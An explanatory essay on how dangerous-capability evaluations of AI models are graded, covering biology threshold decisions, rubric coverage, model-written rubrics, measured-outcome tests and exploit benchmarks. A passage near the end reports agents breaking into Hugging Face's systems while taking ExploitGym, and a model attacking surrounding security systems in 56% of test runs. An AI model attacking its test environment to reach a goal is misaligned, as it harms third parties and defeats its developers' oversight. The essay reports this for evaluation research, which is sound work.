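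The sample is also very small. If the graders had ranked the five plans at random, the two specialist teams would have taken the top two places one time in ten, so even that result would have been weak evidence that specialists do better. A larger exercise could include unaided specialists and a plan with a subtle, deliberate fault. If graders missed the fault, a close contest between the teams would be little evidence about the model.

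Version 5.2 went through a larger exercise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier model Opus 5.5.

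No report in these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overestimating how new an idea is. How much weakness a 3 shows depends on what leading specialists would score for a plan written in the same time. The teams would be far behind if specialists scored 8, but if specialists scored only 4, the low scores would mostly reflect how hard it is to write a feasible plan in two days.

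The estimate of working days saved rose by almost 80% while the best feasibility score stayed low. The model may speed up the parts of research it already does well, such as reviewing the literature and analysing data, without fixing the faults that make a plan fail, which would fit Anthropic's account. But the same pattern would appear if graders scored feasibility too harshly, because they can estimate the time saved without believing that the plan would work.

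### A decision without a passing score

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. They objected to how much the decision depends on subjective ratings from a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They also wanted people outside the company to examine the unpublished evidence.

The chemistry ratings show why the number of experts matters. Two experts gave a 3 and one gave a 0, so the result is 3 by the median but 2 by the mean. The expert who gave the 0 may have worked on a topic that the model handled badly, asked less effective questions or applied the scale more strictly, and three ratings are too few to tell which. Twelve experts would roughly halve the uncertainty in the average, but they could not correct for something that chemists in general overlook.

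Outside access would address a different weakness. An outsider who could read the experts' transcripts might find a sound idea that a rater had dismissed, which nobody could find from a median alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic published METR's findings. For chemical and biological risks, outside groups ran or graded individual exercises, but the September card contains no independent assessment of the overall decision. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested version 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

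Mowshowitz also agrees that version 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic sets numerical benchmarks for its automated tests, but no particular rating or feasibility score means that a model has reached CB-2. This lets the company consider the quality of the evidence as well as the total, and prevents one disputed criterion from deciding whether a model passes. But without such a cutoff, a series of modest improvements could each look too small to matter.

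SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that this problem is worse in biology than it was in computer security, because biological capability is harder to observe and measure. In hacking, the dangerous level of ability was easier to define, and experts could watch models pass the milestones on the way to it. SecureBio helps to write several of these tests, so it could benefit from more work of this kind, but Anthropic's difficulties with its own evidence support the argument.

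A developer could write down in advance which findings would lead it to treat a model as CB-2. One such finding could be that generalists using the model matched unaided leading specialists in two separate exercises, even if no rater gave a 4. The graders might still miss good work, but the developer could no longer explain away each result after seeing it.

### What the reports leave out about grading

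Under McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, developers should report how experts wrote and checked the answer key or rubric. If people graded the test, developers should also report the graders' qualifications and how their grades were combined. If the grading was automatic, developers should identify the grader and explain how they checked the results.

Anthropic's September card does some of this well. It includes both scales the red teamers used and plots each expert's ratings separately, so readers can see the disagreement behind the averages. It also gives the expert baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test and reports the faults in the DNA-synthesis screening test. Reporting those faults is more useful than a precise score would have been, because readers learn how far to trust the result.

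The card describes the long-form virology tasks in much less detail. It names the organisations that helped develop them and states the cut-off, but it doesn't identify the grader or give the number of criteria. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of these and the other CB-1 tests, so anyone who wants to compare scores across models has to piece the method together from several documents and check that it stayed the same. The card also doesn't report how closely the graders of the crop exercise agreed, which readers need to know to interpret the finding that the graders could not tell the teams apart.

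OpenAI's "High" level in biology is close to CB-1, but the company's reports rely more on sets of short questions. The threshold for TroubleshootingBench in the GPT-6 Astra card comes from scientists who sat the same test, so part of the effect of harsh grading can cancel out by lowering their scores as well as the model's. Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for the long-form tasks is fixed, so harsh grading would lower only the model's score.

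Google DeepMind's spring 2025 report, like its two rivals' reports, gave no example question, so outsiders can't judge whether its grading would accept more than one valid method.

A developer could answer every question about grading in the standard and still leave the rubric's coverage unknown. To fill that gap, it would also need to report how many low-scoring answers experts reread without the rubric, and how many of those they found correct. For the first long-form virology task, a few dozen such readings could show whether the missing fifth of the marks reflects real mistakes or steps that the rubric's writers did not anticipate.

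## Can revised or model-written rubrics credit answers beyond their authors?

If virologists reread the low-scoring answers from a long-form task and conclude that several would work, the developer could amend the rubric and regrade every answer. For the next test, it could have more experts or a language model write the rubric. These remedies differ mainly in who decides that an unforeseen answer is right.

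### Changing the rubric after reading the answers

Examiners already revise their rubrics as they grade. Nagl proposes a procedure for law exams in which an answer that uses an unforeseen approach goes to the examiner. If the examiner finds a defect in the rubric, they issue a new version, document the change and regrade every candidate's answer on the changed criteria. Candidates can also object to a grade, and German law then requires the examiners themselves to reconsider it.

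An AI system doesn't appeal its score, so the judge has to flag answers that don't match the rubric but look sound. On the PCR item, the judge would score the new-primer answer 0.6 and flag it. Experts would then decide whether to accept the answer, preferably without seeing the score, because second readers are drawn towards a grade they have already seen, as Nagl notes. If they accept the method, the amended rubric can offer two ways to earn the last four points, and the answer scores 1.0.

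The developer must then regrade every system's answers, and those of the human experts who set the baseline, since some of those answers may have lost marks for the same idea. Otherwise part of the newest system's lead would come from an easier rubric. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath also began with flags from AI systems, which people then checked.

An answer regains its marks only if the judge flags it and the experts accept it. Suppose coverage starts at 0.85. If the judge flags 70% of the correct answers that the rubric rejects and the experts accept 90% of those, coverage rises to about 0.94.

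Even careful authors will need to revise their rubrics, because the criteria people use to grade a model's outputs change as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, which compares it to teachers updating a rubric as they discover common errors. The paper adds that some criteria make sense only in light of particular outputs, and warns that a change of model may require people to rethink their criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the finding with a tool that helps people work out scoring rules by comparing outputs, instead of asking for the rules in advance.

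New criteria can also reflect the answers people read rather than the task. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people and models both changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and that people tended to add points about formatting and readability. It raises the question of how much of this was a real change of standard and how much a reaction to those outputs. If experts amend a hazard rubric after reading only one system's answers, the new version may favour that system.

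Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, automated the whole cycle of rubric revision for spreadsheet tasks. Models attempt a task, and other AI agents compare the attempts, look for criteria that penalize valid alternatives or miss real differences, and edit the rubric. When three models supplied the attempts (two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic), the system changed 29 of 259 rubrics. With a single attempt it changed 30, but only nine rubrics changed in both cases, so the choice of attempts strongly affects which faults the system finds.

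AI agents then audited 19 repairs on tasks where a single attempt had revealed no fault. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse, in one case by accepting a mistake that all three models shared. They also found the benchmark's reference solution wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. Experts should therefore recheck a standard when several systems agree on an answer that contradicts it, but they shouldn't treat that agreement as proof. No human expert checked the audit, so it may share the models' blind spots.

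The judge must also apply the amended rubric. Bagaria and colleagues kept health answers fixed and reversed the meaning of a criterion, which should always reverse the verdict. It did so in only 16.8% of cases for the model Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. These were small models, and some criteria may not have been properly reversed, but a developer can easily test its own judge by regrading the new-primer answer along with one that uses the same method badly, and confirming that only the good one gains marks.

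### When experts can recognise what they would not have written

Revising a rubric after reading answers can help it credit more good approaches, because following and checking one approach is often easier than thinking of every good one in advance.

This advantage shrinks as answers get longer. Suppose a reader wrongly objects to 2% of the sound steps in unfamiliar work. A flawless five-step answer would draw no objection 90% of the time, but a flawless 40-step plan only 45% of the time. Real faults are also harder to find in long plans, since step 31 may fail because of a choice made in step 4.

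A plan can also contain errors outside the reader's field, such as formulation mistakes that a virologist might miss. Dividing the plan among specialists helps, but they may all miss a problem in how the parts fit together.

Persuasive answers are harder still, because a wrong claim can come with evidence that looks sound. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations that three AI systems attached to answers about biomedical research. All but 0.7% led to real papers, but one judge found that 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim, and a judge from another developer put the figure at 10.6%. One answer cited an eye disease study for a figure on how well a vaccine worked. An expert who checked only that the paper existed would have counted the claim as supported.

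The revised rubric covers more than the experts would have written down, but it is still limited to what they can recognise as sound, because hazardous tasks usually have no laboratory result to check their judgement against.

### The errors that nobody rereads

Experts can't reread every answer, but if they review only those on which the rubric and the judge's own opinion differ, they will miss any errors the two share. Reviewing only disagreements is called discrepant resolution in diagnostic testing. Researchers retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree and treat every agreement as correct, which makes the tests look more accurate than they are.

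Suppose a system gives 200 answers, of which 120 are correct. The judge grades each one with the rubric, then says whether it would accept the answer if there were no rubric:

| Rubric | Judge's own opinion | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Accept | 97 | 6 |
| Pass | Reject | 5 | 2 |
| Fail | Accept | 12 | 10 |
| Fail | Reject | 6 | 62 |

Experts reread the 29 answers in the two middle rows and grade every one correctly. The system's corrected score is 60%, which matches its true score only because the six wrong answers still given credit offset the six correct answers still denied it.

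The experts will misjudge the rubric, however. The rubric passed 108 of the 120 answers they count as correct, so they estimate its coverage at 0.90 when it is really 0.85. They also estimate that it passes 2.5% of wrong answers (2 of 80), when it really passes 10%. If the developer used these estimates to correct the score of 0.8125 from the earlier example, the developer would get (0.8125 − 0.025)/(0.90 − 0.025) = 0.90, although the system is actually right 95% of the time.

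The bias comes from the 12 answers on which the rubric and the judge were both wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's remedy, checking a random sample of the agreements, would help. If experts also reread a third of the 171 answers on which the two agreed, they would find about four of these mistakes and could multiply by three to estimate the total.

Rereading only the failed answers is worse still, as the earlier example of the weak system showed. Nagl describes a more balanced review of US law exams, which looked at the largest gaps between professors' grades and a model's and found errors in both. Even a review like that can't count the errors that the professors and the model shared.

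### Adding more experts

A larger group of experts can make the rubric cover more approaches before anyone takes the test. If each expert has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular sound approach, and their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 66% with three experts and 97% with ten. Experts with the same training add much less, because they tend to have the same ideas. For the PCR item, three biologists who all start with the temperature would contribute fewer approaches than one of them working with a primer designer and an enzyme specialist.

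Additional experts can't supply approaches that none of them knows. If a fifth of a system's correct answers use such approaches and earn no credit, the share of correct answers that get credit can't exceed 80%, however many experts contribute.

How the developer combines the contributions also matters. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for questions from people affected by pancreatic cancer. Two oncology fellows worked independently on each question, and a model merged criteria that meant the same thing and kept the rest. A third fellow then decided which criteria stayed, and so had the final say on any unusual one.

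Merging suits medical advice, where a good answer may need the points that both fellows raised, but it works badly for alternative methods. Suppose one expert writes the four temperature criteria for the PCR item, another writes four criteria for testing new primers, and they agree on the other six. The merged list has 14 criteria, so an answer that uses either method gets 10/14, or 0.71. The new-primer answer gains a little, but the original expert's answer drops from 1.0 to 0.71. The rubric has to present the two methods as alternatives to give both full credit.

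Long rubrics can also penalize short answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the Claude models scored lowest among the proprietary systems they tested, and they attribute this mainly to short responses that didn't cover every rubric item.

Averaging experts' grades is another form of pooling, but it improves consistency more than coverage. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which the reliability of law professors' essay grades was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. If all 17 misunderstand an unusual answer, the average will be consistently too low. Majority rule has a similar effect. In a study of Thai bar exams, three examiners split where the regulations were silent. Of 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A panel that wants to credit unusual methods could let any member add a method unless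 another member can explain why it would fail, although this would also let in more bad methods.

### Rubrics written by models

A language model can write a rubric quickly and may include approaches that the available experts don't know. If nobody reviews the rubric, the model's criteria are final, though a judge can still misapply them.

Jeong applied model-written checklists to 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, for which no expert could supply an answer key. A model writes five to eight criteria for each question before grading begins, and the criteria then stay fixed. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Under its criteria, an answer must mention a particular biological mechanism, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that any is proven.

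Judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 when they scored answers on general qualities and 0.82 when they used the fixed checklists. Jeong left the comparison with human experts for later work.

The judges have less to disagree about because they all use the same checklist of what a good answer to an open question should contain. Any specific checklist would probably have this effect, even a wrong one, so, as with Lin's exam judges, the agreement doesn't show that the marks are right.

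Jeong's checklists would be especially bad at recognising a breakthrough. They can deduct marks for "asserting a definitive answer to an open question", so a system that had solved the problem might lose marks for saying so. The rule is sensible for Jeong's purpose, which is to test whether systems use evidence properly and admit uncertainty, but a high score is therefore weak evidence that a system can solve the question.

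In the citation audit, the two model judges agreed with each other more than with people about whether papers supported claims. Their agreement with each other was 0.755 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a small check, their agreement with non-experts was only 0.29 and 0.51. The audit did not compare the judges with experts, which matters because the non-experts may have been wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns that a shared preference for fluency over accuracy can grow stronger when models evaluate one another, and that agreement among judges is not enough to validate them.

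### How model-written rubrics compare with experts'

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions that the oncology fellows had used, along with sample responses, and asked it to write rubrics. The 22 tested models scored 17.9 points higher on average under these rubrics than under the fellows'. The top score was 95.2%, close to saturation. The rankings hardly changed, as 18 of the 22 models moved by one place or less.

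Such rubrics may be good enough for comparing models, but a release decision often depends on a fixed cut-off. A system that scored 0.65 under experts' rubrics could pass a cut-off of 0.80 just because a model had rewritten them. The scores don't show which set is better. GPT-5's criteria may have been too easy, or the fellows may have asked for too much. For one question about vitamin C and chemotherapy, the fellows' rubric gives a point for stating the number of patients in each arm of a trial.

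Other comparisons also favour experts. In *RubricBench* (2026), models judged better with their own rubrics than with none, but human-written rubrics improved their performance by roughly another 26%, a gap that was stable across model families. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that generated rubrics missed the detailed clinical criteria in human ones. Guidance from experts can narrow the gap. On three finance benchmarks, rubrics generated with such guidance in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria, compared with 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% for the best unguided method.

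These studies use human rubrics or human judgements as the target, so a good criterion that the experts had missed would count as useless or even as a mistake. *FinAutoRubric* reports that the expert rubrics on its second benchmark, where it matched the fewest criteria, list many facts that the question does not ask for. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where experts ranked the alternatives, a third kind of rubric did significantly better than both human-written rubrics and those a model wrote from its own knowledge. Human-written rubrics are therefore not always the best, although this result still depends on expert judgement.

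Much of a generated rubric's quality may come from the material given to the model. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' main comparison, rubrics from a model that saw only the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6% of wrong outputs and contradicted 14.0% of the benchmark's expected values. A model that also saw how the reference solution changed the spreadsheet wrote rubrics that passed 29.5% and contradicted 2.6%. That model also had more detailed instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference alone, but the result fits Lin's finding that grading depends mostly on the official answer. A rubric based on a reference solution can also inherit its mistakes.

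When experts approve a model's draft rubric, people make the final decision, but the draft may influence them. Sharma and colleagues warn that reviewers can become anchored to the model's criteria and fail to think of their own, so they had people write every criterion from scratch. When they let a model expand the finished criteria, agreement between judges and human graders fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. A developer could limit anchoring by having experts write their own criteria before seeing the draft. Nagl recommends marking which criteria in a draft restate the official solution and which the model added, so that the expert knows which to check most carefully.

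### One model in three roles

The results are hardest to trust when the same model writes the rubric, answers the questions and grades the answers. Suppose a factual error affects the model's answers to 10% of the questions. The model writes criteria that require the wrong answers, gives those answers and marks them correct. It loses no marks for the error, while a model that answers correctly loses up to ten percentage points.

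In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a risk of this kind in their test, which is based on Brazilian university entrance exams. The model Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics, judged the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. It scored 8.60 out of 10 and did not reach the top five, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. The exam boards' official answers also constrained its rubrics.

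Two people graded a sample of the answers to check the judge, Sabiá-4. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82 and with Sabiá-4 at 0.69 and 0.64. The judge's most common mistake was to mark a criterion as met when the human graders did not. But they used rubrics that Sabiá-4 had written, so the check could catch errors in applying the criteria but not approaches missing from the rubrics.

Hasanbeig and colleagues' experiment has the same overlap, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rubrics, judged the spreadsheets and was one of the models under test.

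A developer could instead ask several models to suggest approaches that the rubric lacks, and have experts decide which to accept. By including some suggestions with known flaws, the developer could measure how often the experts accept a bad one.

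## Can dangerous capability be scored without an expert's answer?

Experts who vet a model's suggested approaches can still reject a good one. Some tests avoid this by checking answers with an experiment or a program instead.

A laboratory could turn the PCR item into such a test. Someone deliberately spoils a reaction by using primers that don't fit the template, and a technician then follows each model's procedure for finding the cause. Any procedure that leads to the primers gets full marks, including the new-primer answer and any that no biologist would have thought of. The score is a measured outcome, meaning that an experiment, a program run or the way the data were made determines the result. The test's author has to know the fault, but not every way of finding it.

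This kind of scoring usually gives no partial credit. A plan that is sound except for one slip scores zero, as a useless one would, and a model that guesses among four possible causes gets full marks a quarter of the time.

### Sequence design against 57 people

Anthropic has two automated tests for CB-2 that work this way, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what was measured. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences with numbers as high as possible.

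The prediction score is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the true values. It is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order. The design score is the value of the best sequence the model proposes. Neither score depends on the model's method. The sequences and the objective are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic considers a model's result notable if its average over eight attempts beats the 75th percentile of these people, and sets a second benchmark at the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first benchmark on both scores, but Anthropic does not claim that it passed the second. On prediction, its average beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight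 attempts beat all 57 people.

The second test uses a harmless virus that gene therapies rely on to carry DNA. The model estimates the chance that each of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell will assemble properly, and is scored by comparing its estimates with real measurements. Mythos 5.1 beat Anthropic's benchmark, a standard protein-prediction model. Anthropic has no human scores for this test, so the result doesn't show how Mythos 5.1 compares with experts.

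Mythos 5.1 did well on both tests, even though the experts' ratings and comments led Anthropic to place it below CB-2. The raters may have been too harsh or, as Anthropic believes, the model may be excellent at analysing data but poor at deciding what to do with the results.

### The value of a sequence that did not exist before

The prediction score relies on values Dyno had before the test began. The design score is harder to interpret because the model has just invented the sequence. Anthropic calls the value of a new design its "ground-truth function" but does not explain how Dyno determines it. Dyno might make the sequence and measure it, look it up in a larger set of measurements than the one it hands out, or estimate the sequence's value with a computer model.

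An estimate would also be limited, because a computer model of this kind learns from sequences that someone has already measured. If a new design worked for a reason not seen in those sequences, the model could give it a low value, much as the PCR rubric gives the new-primer answer 0.6. It could also overrate designs that would fail in the laboratory. The people and AI systems taking the test fit their own models to similar data, so they may share some of the estimator's errors and gain marks for them.

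Laboratory measurement would avoid that limit, but the design score is the highest measured value, so measurement error tends to inflate it. If a system proposed 100 equally good designs, the highest reading would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations of measurement error above their true value. The median of all the designs is much less affected by this error. Anthropic now also reports the median, because it shows the differences between recent models more clearly.

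Anthropic's other protein tests use both kinds of scoring. When models generate new proteins, a grader checks whether the proteins meet the stated constraints, how confidently a program predicts that they will fold, and how new they are. In another test, models rank proteins that a laboratory has already made and measured. Models can't score well on this second test by favoring proteins that only look good to a program, but the test covers only proteins that have already been made.

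### Did the model have enough to work with?

People had two to three hours for the RNA task. For each attempt, a model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Outside reviewers objected that the model's budget was too small. They compared the $50 price of a million Fable 5.1 tokens with the $150 to $250 hourly wage of a suitable scientist, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the test understates the model's ability, even if the scoring is fair.

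Equal cost isn't obviously the right comparison, since being cheap is part of what makes a model useful. The comparison may even favour the models slightly, because people who took the test in its early years had older software. But the objection is a good one for a danger test, because the developer wants to know the most a model can do, and a determined user would spend more than $50.

Anthropic also ran a version with two million tokens and 24 hours, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the model also saw eight scored reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, so the improvement may have come from the reports rather than the larger budget. Running the original task at several budgets would show whether a larger budget alone raises the score. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the developer would know that it had not yet measured the model's best performance.

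### Questions that the expert panel could not answer

A test can also require the model to recover an established fact from raw data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions of this kind. Specialists wrote them, but each answer had to come from a controlled or independently confirmed property of the data rather than a scientist's interpretation. In one question, the model must identify which gene researchers switched off in a set of samples. In another, it must identify which virus infected a patient, which a PCR test had already identified. Models can use any method and are graded only on their final answer.

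The question writers had to submit an analysis showing that the data contained evidence for the answer, but they did not have to be able to solve the questions themselves. Such an analysis is much easier for someone who already knows what to look for.

Up to five specialists then attempted each question. At least one of them solved 76 of the questions. After Anthropic removed four faulty questions, there were 23 that none of them had solved. Mythos Preview scored 30% on those 23. If the answer key had come from the panel's attempts, it would have had no correct answers for those questions, and the model would have got no credit for solving any of them.

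The 30% is an average over five attempts at each question. The Decoder gives it more exactly as 29.6%, which corresponds to 34 correct answers in 115 attempts. The model may have solved more than 30% of the questions at least once, but some of them only occasionally.

Anthropic published an analysis of how often models could repeat their successes. Mythos Preview wrote it, and Anthropic's researchers thought it held up. Its detailed figures for the hard questions are for the older models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6:

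| Share of the questions each model solved at least once | Opus 4.6, questions the panel solved | Opus 4.6, hard questions | Sonnet 4.6, questions the panel solved | Sonnet 4.6, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least 4 of 5 attempts | 86% | 44% | 75% | 22% |
| Solved in only 1 or 2 of 5 attempts | 9% | 44% | 9% | 56% |

Opus 4.6 scored 23.5% on the hard questions. That score and the reported percentages imply that it solved nine of them at least once, but only four reliably. According to the analysis, every model, including Mythos Preview, had many successes on the hard questions that it could not reliably repeat.

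Some of the occasional successes were probably guesses. If a question has ten plausible answers, a model guessing at random will pick the right one at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but will almost never pick it four times. The reliable successes are therefore the best evidence that a model found something the panel had missed. They don't show that it surpassed all experts, because a larger or different panel might have solved some of these questions.

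Anthropic's newer models have done better. By September, Opus 5 scored 51.8% on the hard questions and Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1%, while both scored about 90% on the questions that the panel had solved. Models could still improve on the hard questions, but nobody knows by how much, because some of the questions they still miss may be impossible to answer from the data.

The answers can still be wrong, for example if someone mislabelled a sample. But that kind of error lowers the scores of conventional and inventive methods alike, whereas a narrow rubric mainly lowers the scores of inventive ones.

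### When a program checks the goal

Computer security offers some of the clearest measured outcomes, because a program can check whether an attack reached its goal. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides progress into 16 checkpoints in five tiers, and code built into the target software verifies each checkpoint. These checks depend only on the attack's effect, so any working method counts, whereas the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified often accepted only one particular fix.

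The news site gentic.news reports that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, read Mythos Preview's attempts and found that in one, the model had developed a technique he and a colleague had earlier dismissed as too complex. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but it is the kind of case rubrics handle worst, because a rubric written by Lee might well have left that technique out.

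Program-checked tests can still saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model, gives these scores:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 version | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |

Astra got a perfect score on the original ExploitBench, so the benchmark's grading did not prevent a capable system from reaching the maximum, but the test is now saturated.

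Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the score combines five attempts at each flaw. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that Astra succeeds every time. Combining attempts is reasonable in cybersecurity because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again. By contrast, someone with five different answers to a biology question often can't tell which one is right.

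The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so Astra may also have remembered some solutions from its training data. Because of this concern, OpenAI built the newer version from 20 recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure memory alone, because the newer version counts only complete success, and OpenAI warns that some of its tasks may be impossible. Sol's 5.5% also understates its ability, because the test's turn limit often stopped it early. It scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

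A task's rules can exclude an unforeseen answer even when a program checks whether the model reached the goal. In ExploitGym, the model must reach the goal through one specified flaw. Models sometimes use a different one, so a judge examines each success and counts only those that used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had taken the test. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. While taking OpenAI's newer test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which is stronger evidence of danger than most of the successes the test was built to count. A developer could report both how often the model reached the goal by any route and how often it used the intended flaw.

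*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes tasks in which the model gets a checkable goal on current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no prescribed method. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for Sol. The testers don't need to know a solution, but when every model fails, they can't be sure that one exists.

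A model can also reach a checkable goal by cheating. OpenAI reports that agents taking ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. If a developer misses such cheating, the score will overstate how well the model can do the assigned task, though the cheating may itself be a dangerous ability.

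### Novices in a real laboratory

A program can't measure whether advice would help someone in a laboratory, so researchers have to let people try it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

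The participants received goals but no protocols, and they could make as many attempts as they liked. Staff measured the results without knowing which group each sample came from, so an unusual method counted if it worked.

Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, so the trial found no significant benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the stage. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

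The available models included o3, which had scored about twice the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. The expert-written test was therefore more alarming than the trial's result, and harsh grading can't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave them wrong details on one of the harder tasks. The trial measures what novices achieve with a model, and the same model could help an expert far more.

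The result is also weak evidence that models don't help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old by now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

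### What harmless stand-ins leave out

The biological tests described here all use harmless stand-ins, which are also less likely to trigger refusals. Anthropic ran its two sequence tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, not the earlier version it used for many other biology tests.

But nobody can safely check whether a stand-in tracks the hazard. A model might do well on RNA sequences with plenty of data and badly on a dangerous organism about which little is public. Developers can at least look at whether harmless tests agree with one another. Anthropic's September system card includes three that compare answers with laboratory measurements or other established facts:

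| | BioMysteryBench, hard questions | Predicting the effects of mutations | Ranking protein designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.8% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 44.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 44.7% | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.4% | 36.6% | 41.3% |

Sonnet 5 comes last on all three tests, but the order of the other models changes, and some of the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. Tests like these can probably distinguish a strong model from a clearly weaker one on a related task they don't cover. But they are a poor guide to which of two strong models would be more dangerous, or to whether either has passed a particular threshold.

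Most measurements also cover single steps. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the participants with models grew cells successfully, but only 5.2% completed all three core tasks. A developer who had measured only cell growth would have had a very different impression of the risk. Even the full trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Single-step results can also understate the risk, because a group that fails at one step may find a way around it or recruit someone who can do it.

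Experts still choose what to measure, and that choice can matter more than the accuracy of the measurement. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins for 15 targets. More than 20% of each model's designs succeeded overall, but the rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%. A test using only one target could therefore have greatly underestimated or overestimated a model's ability.

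Some abilities have no result that can be measured quickly. A laboratory can score a sequence within weeks, but it may take many months to learn whether a team was right to abandon one line of research for another. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 largely because its ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor, and both are slow to measure. A developer could test these abilities with a harmless research project that runs for months and ends in a laboratory result, but the developer would probably have released a newer model by then.
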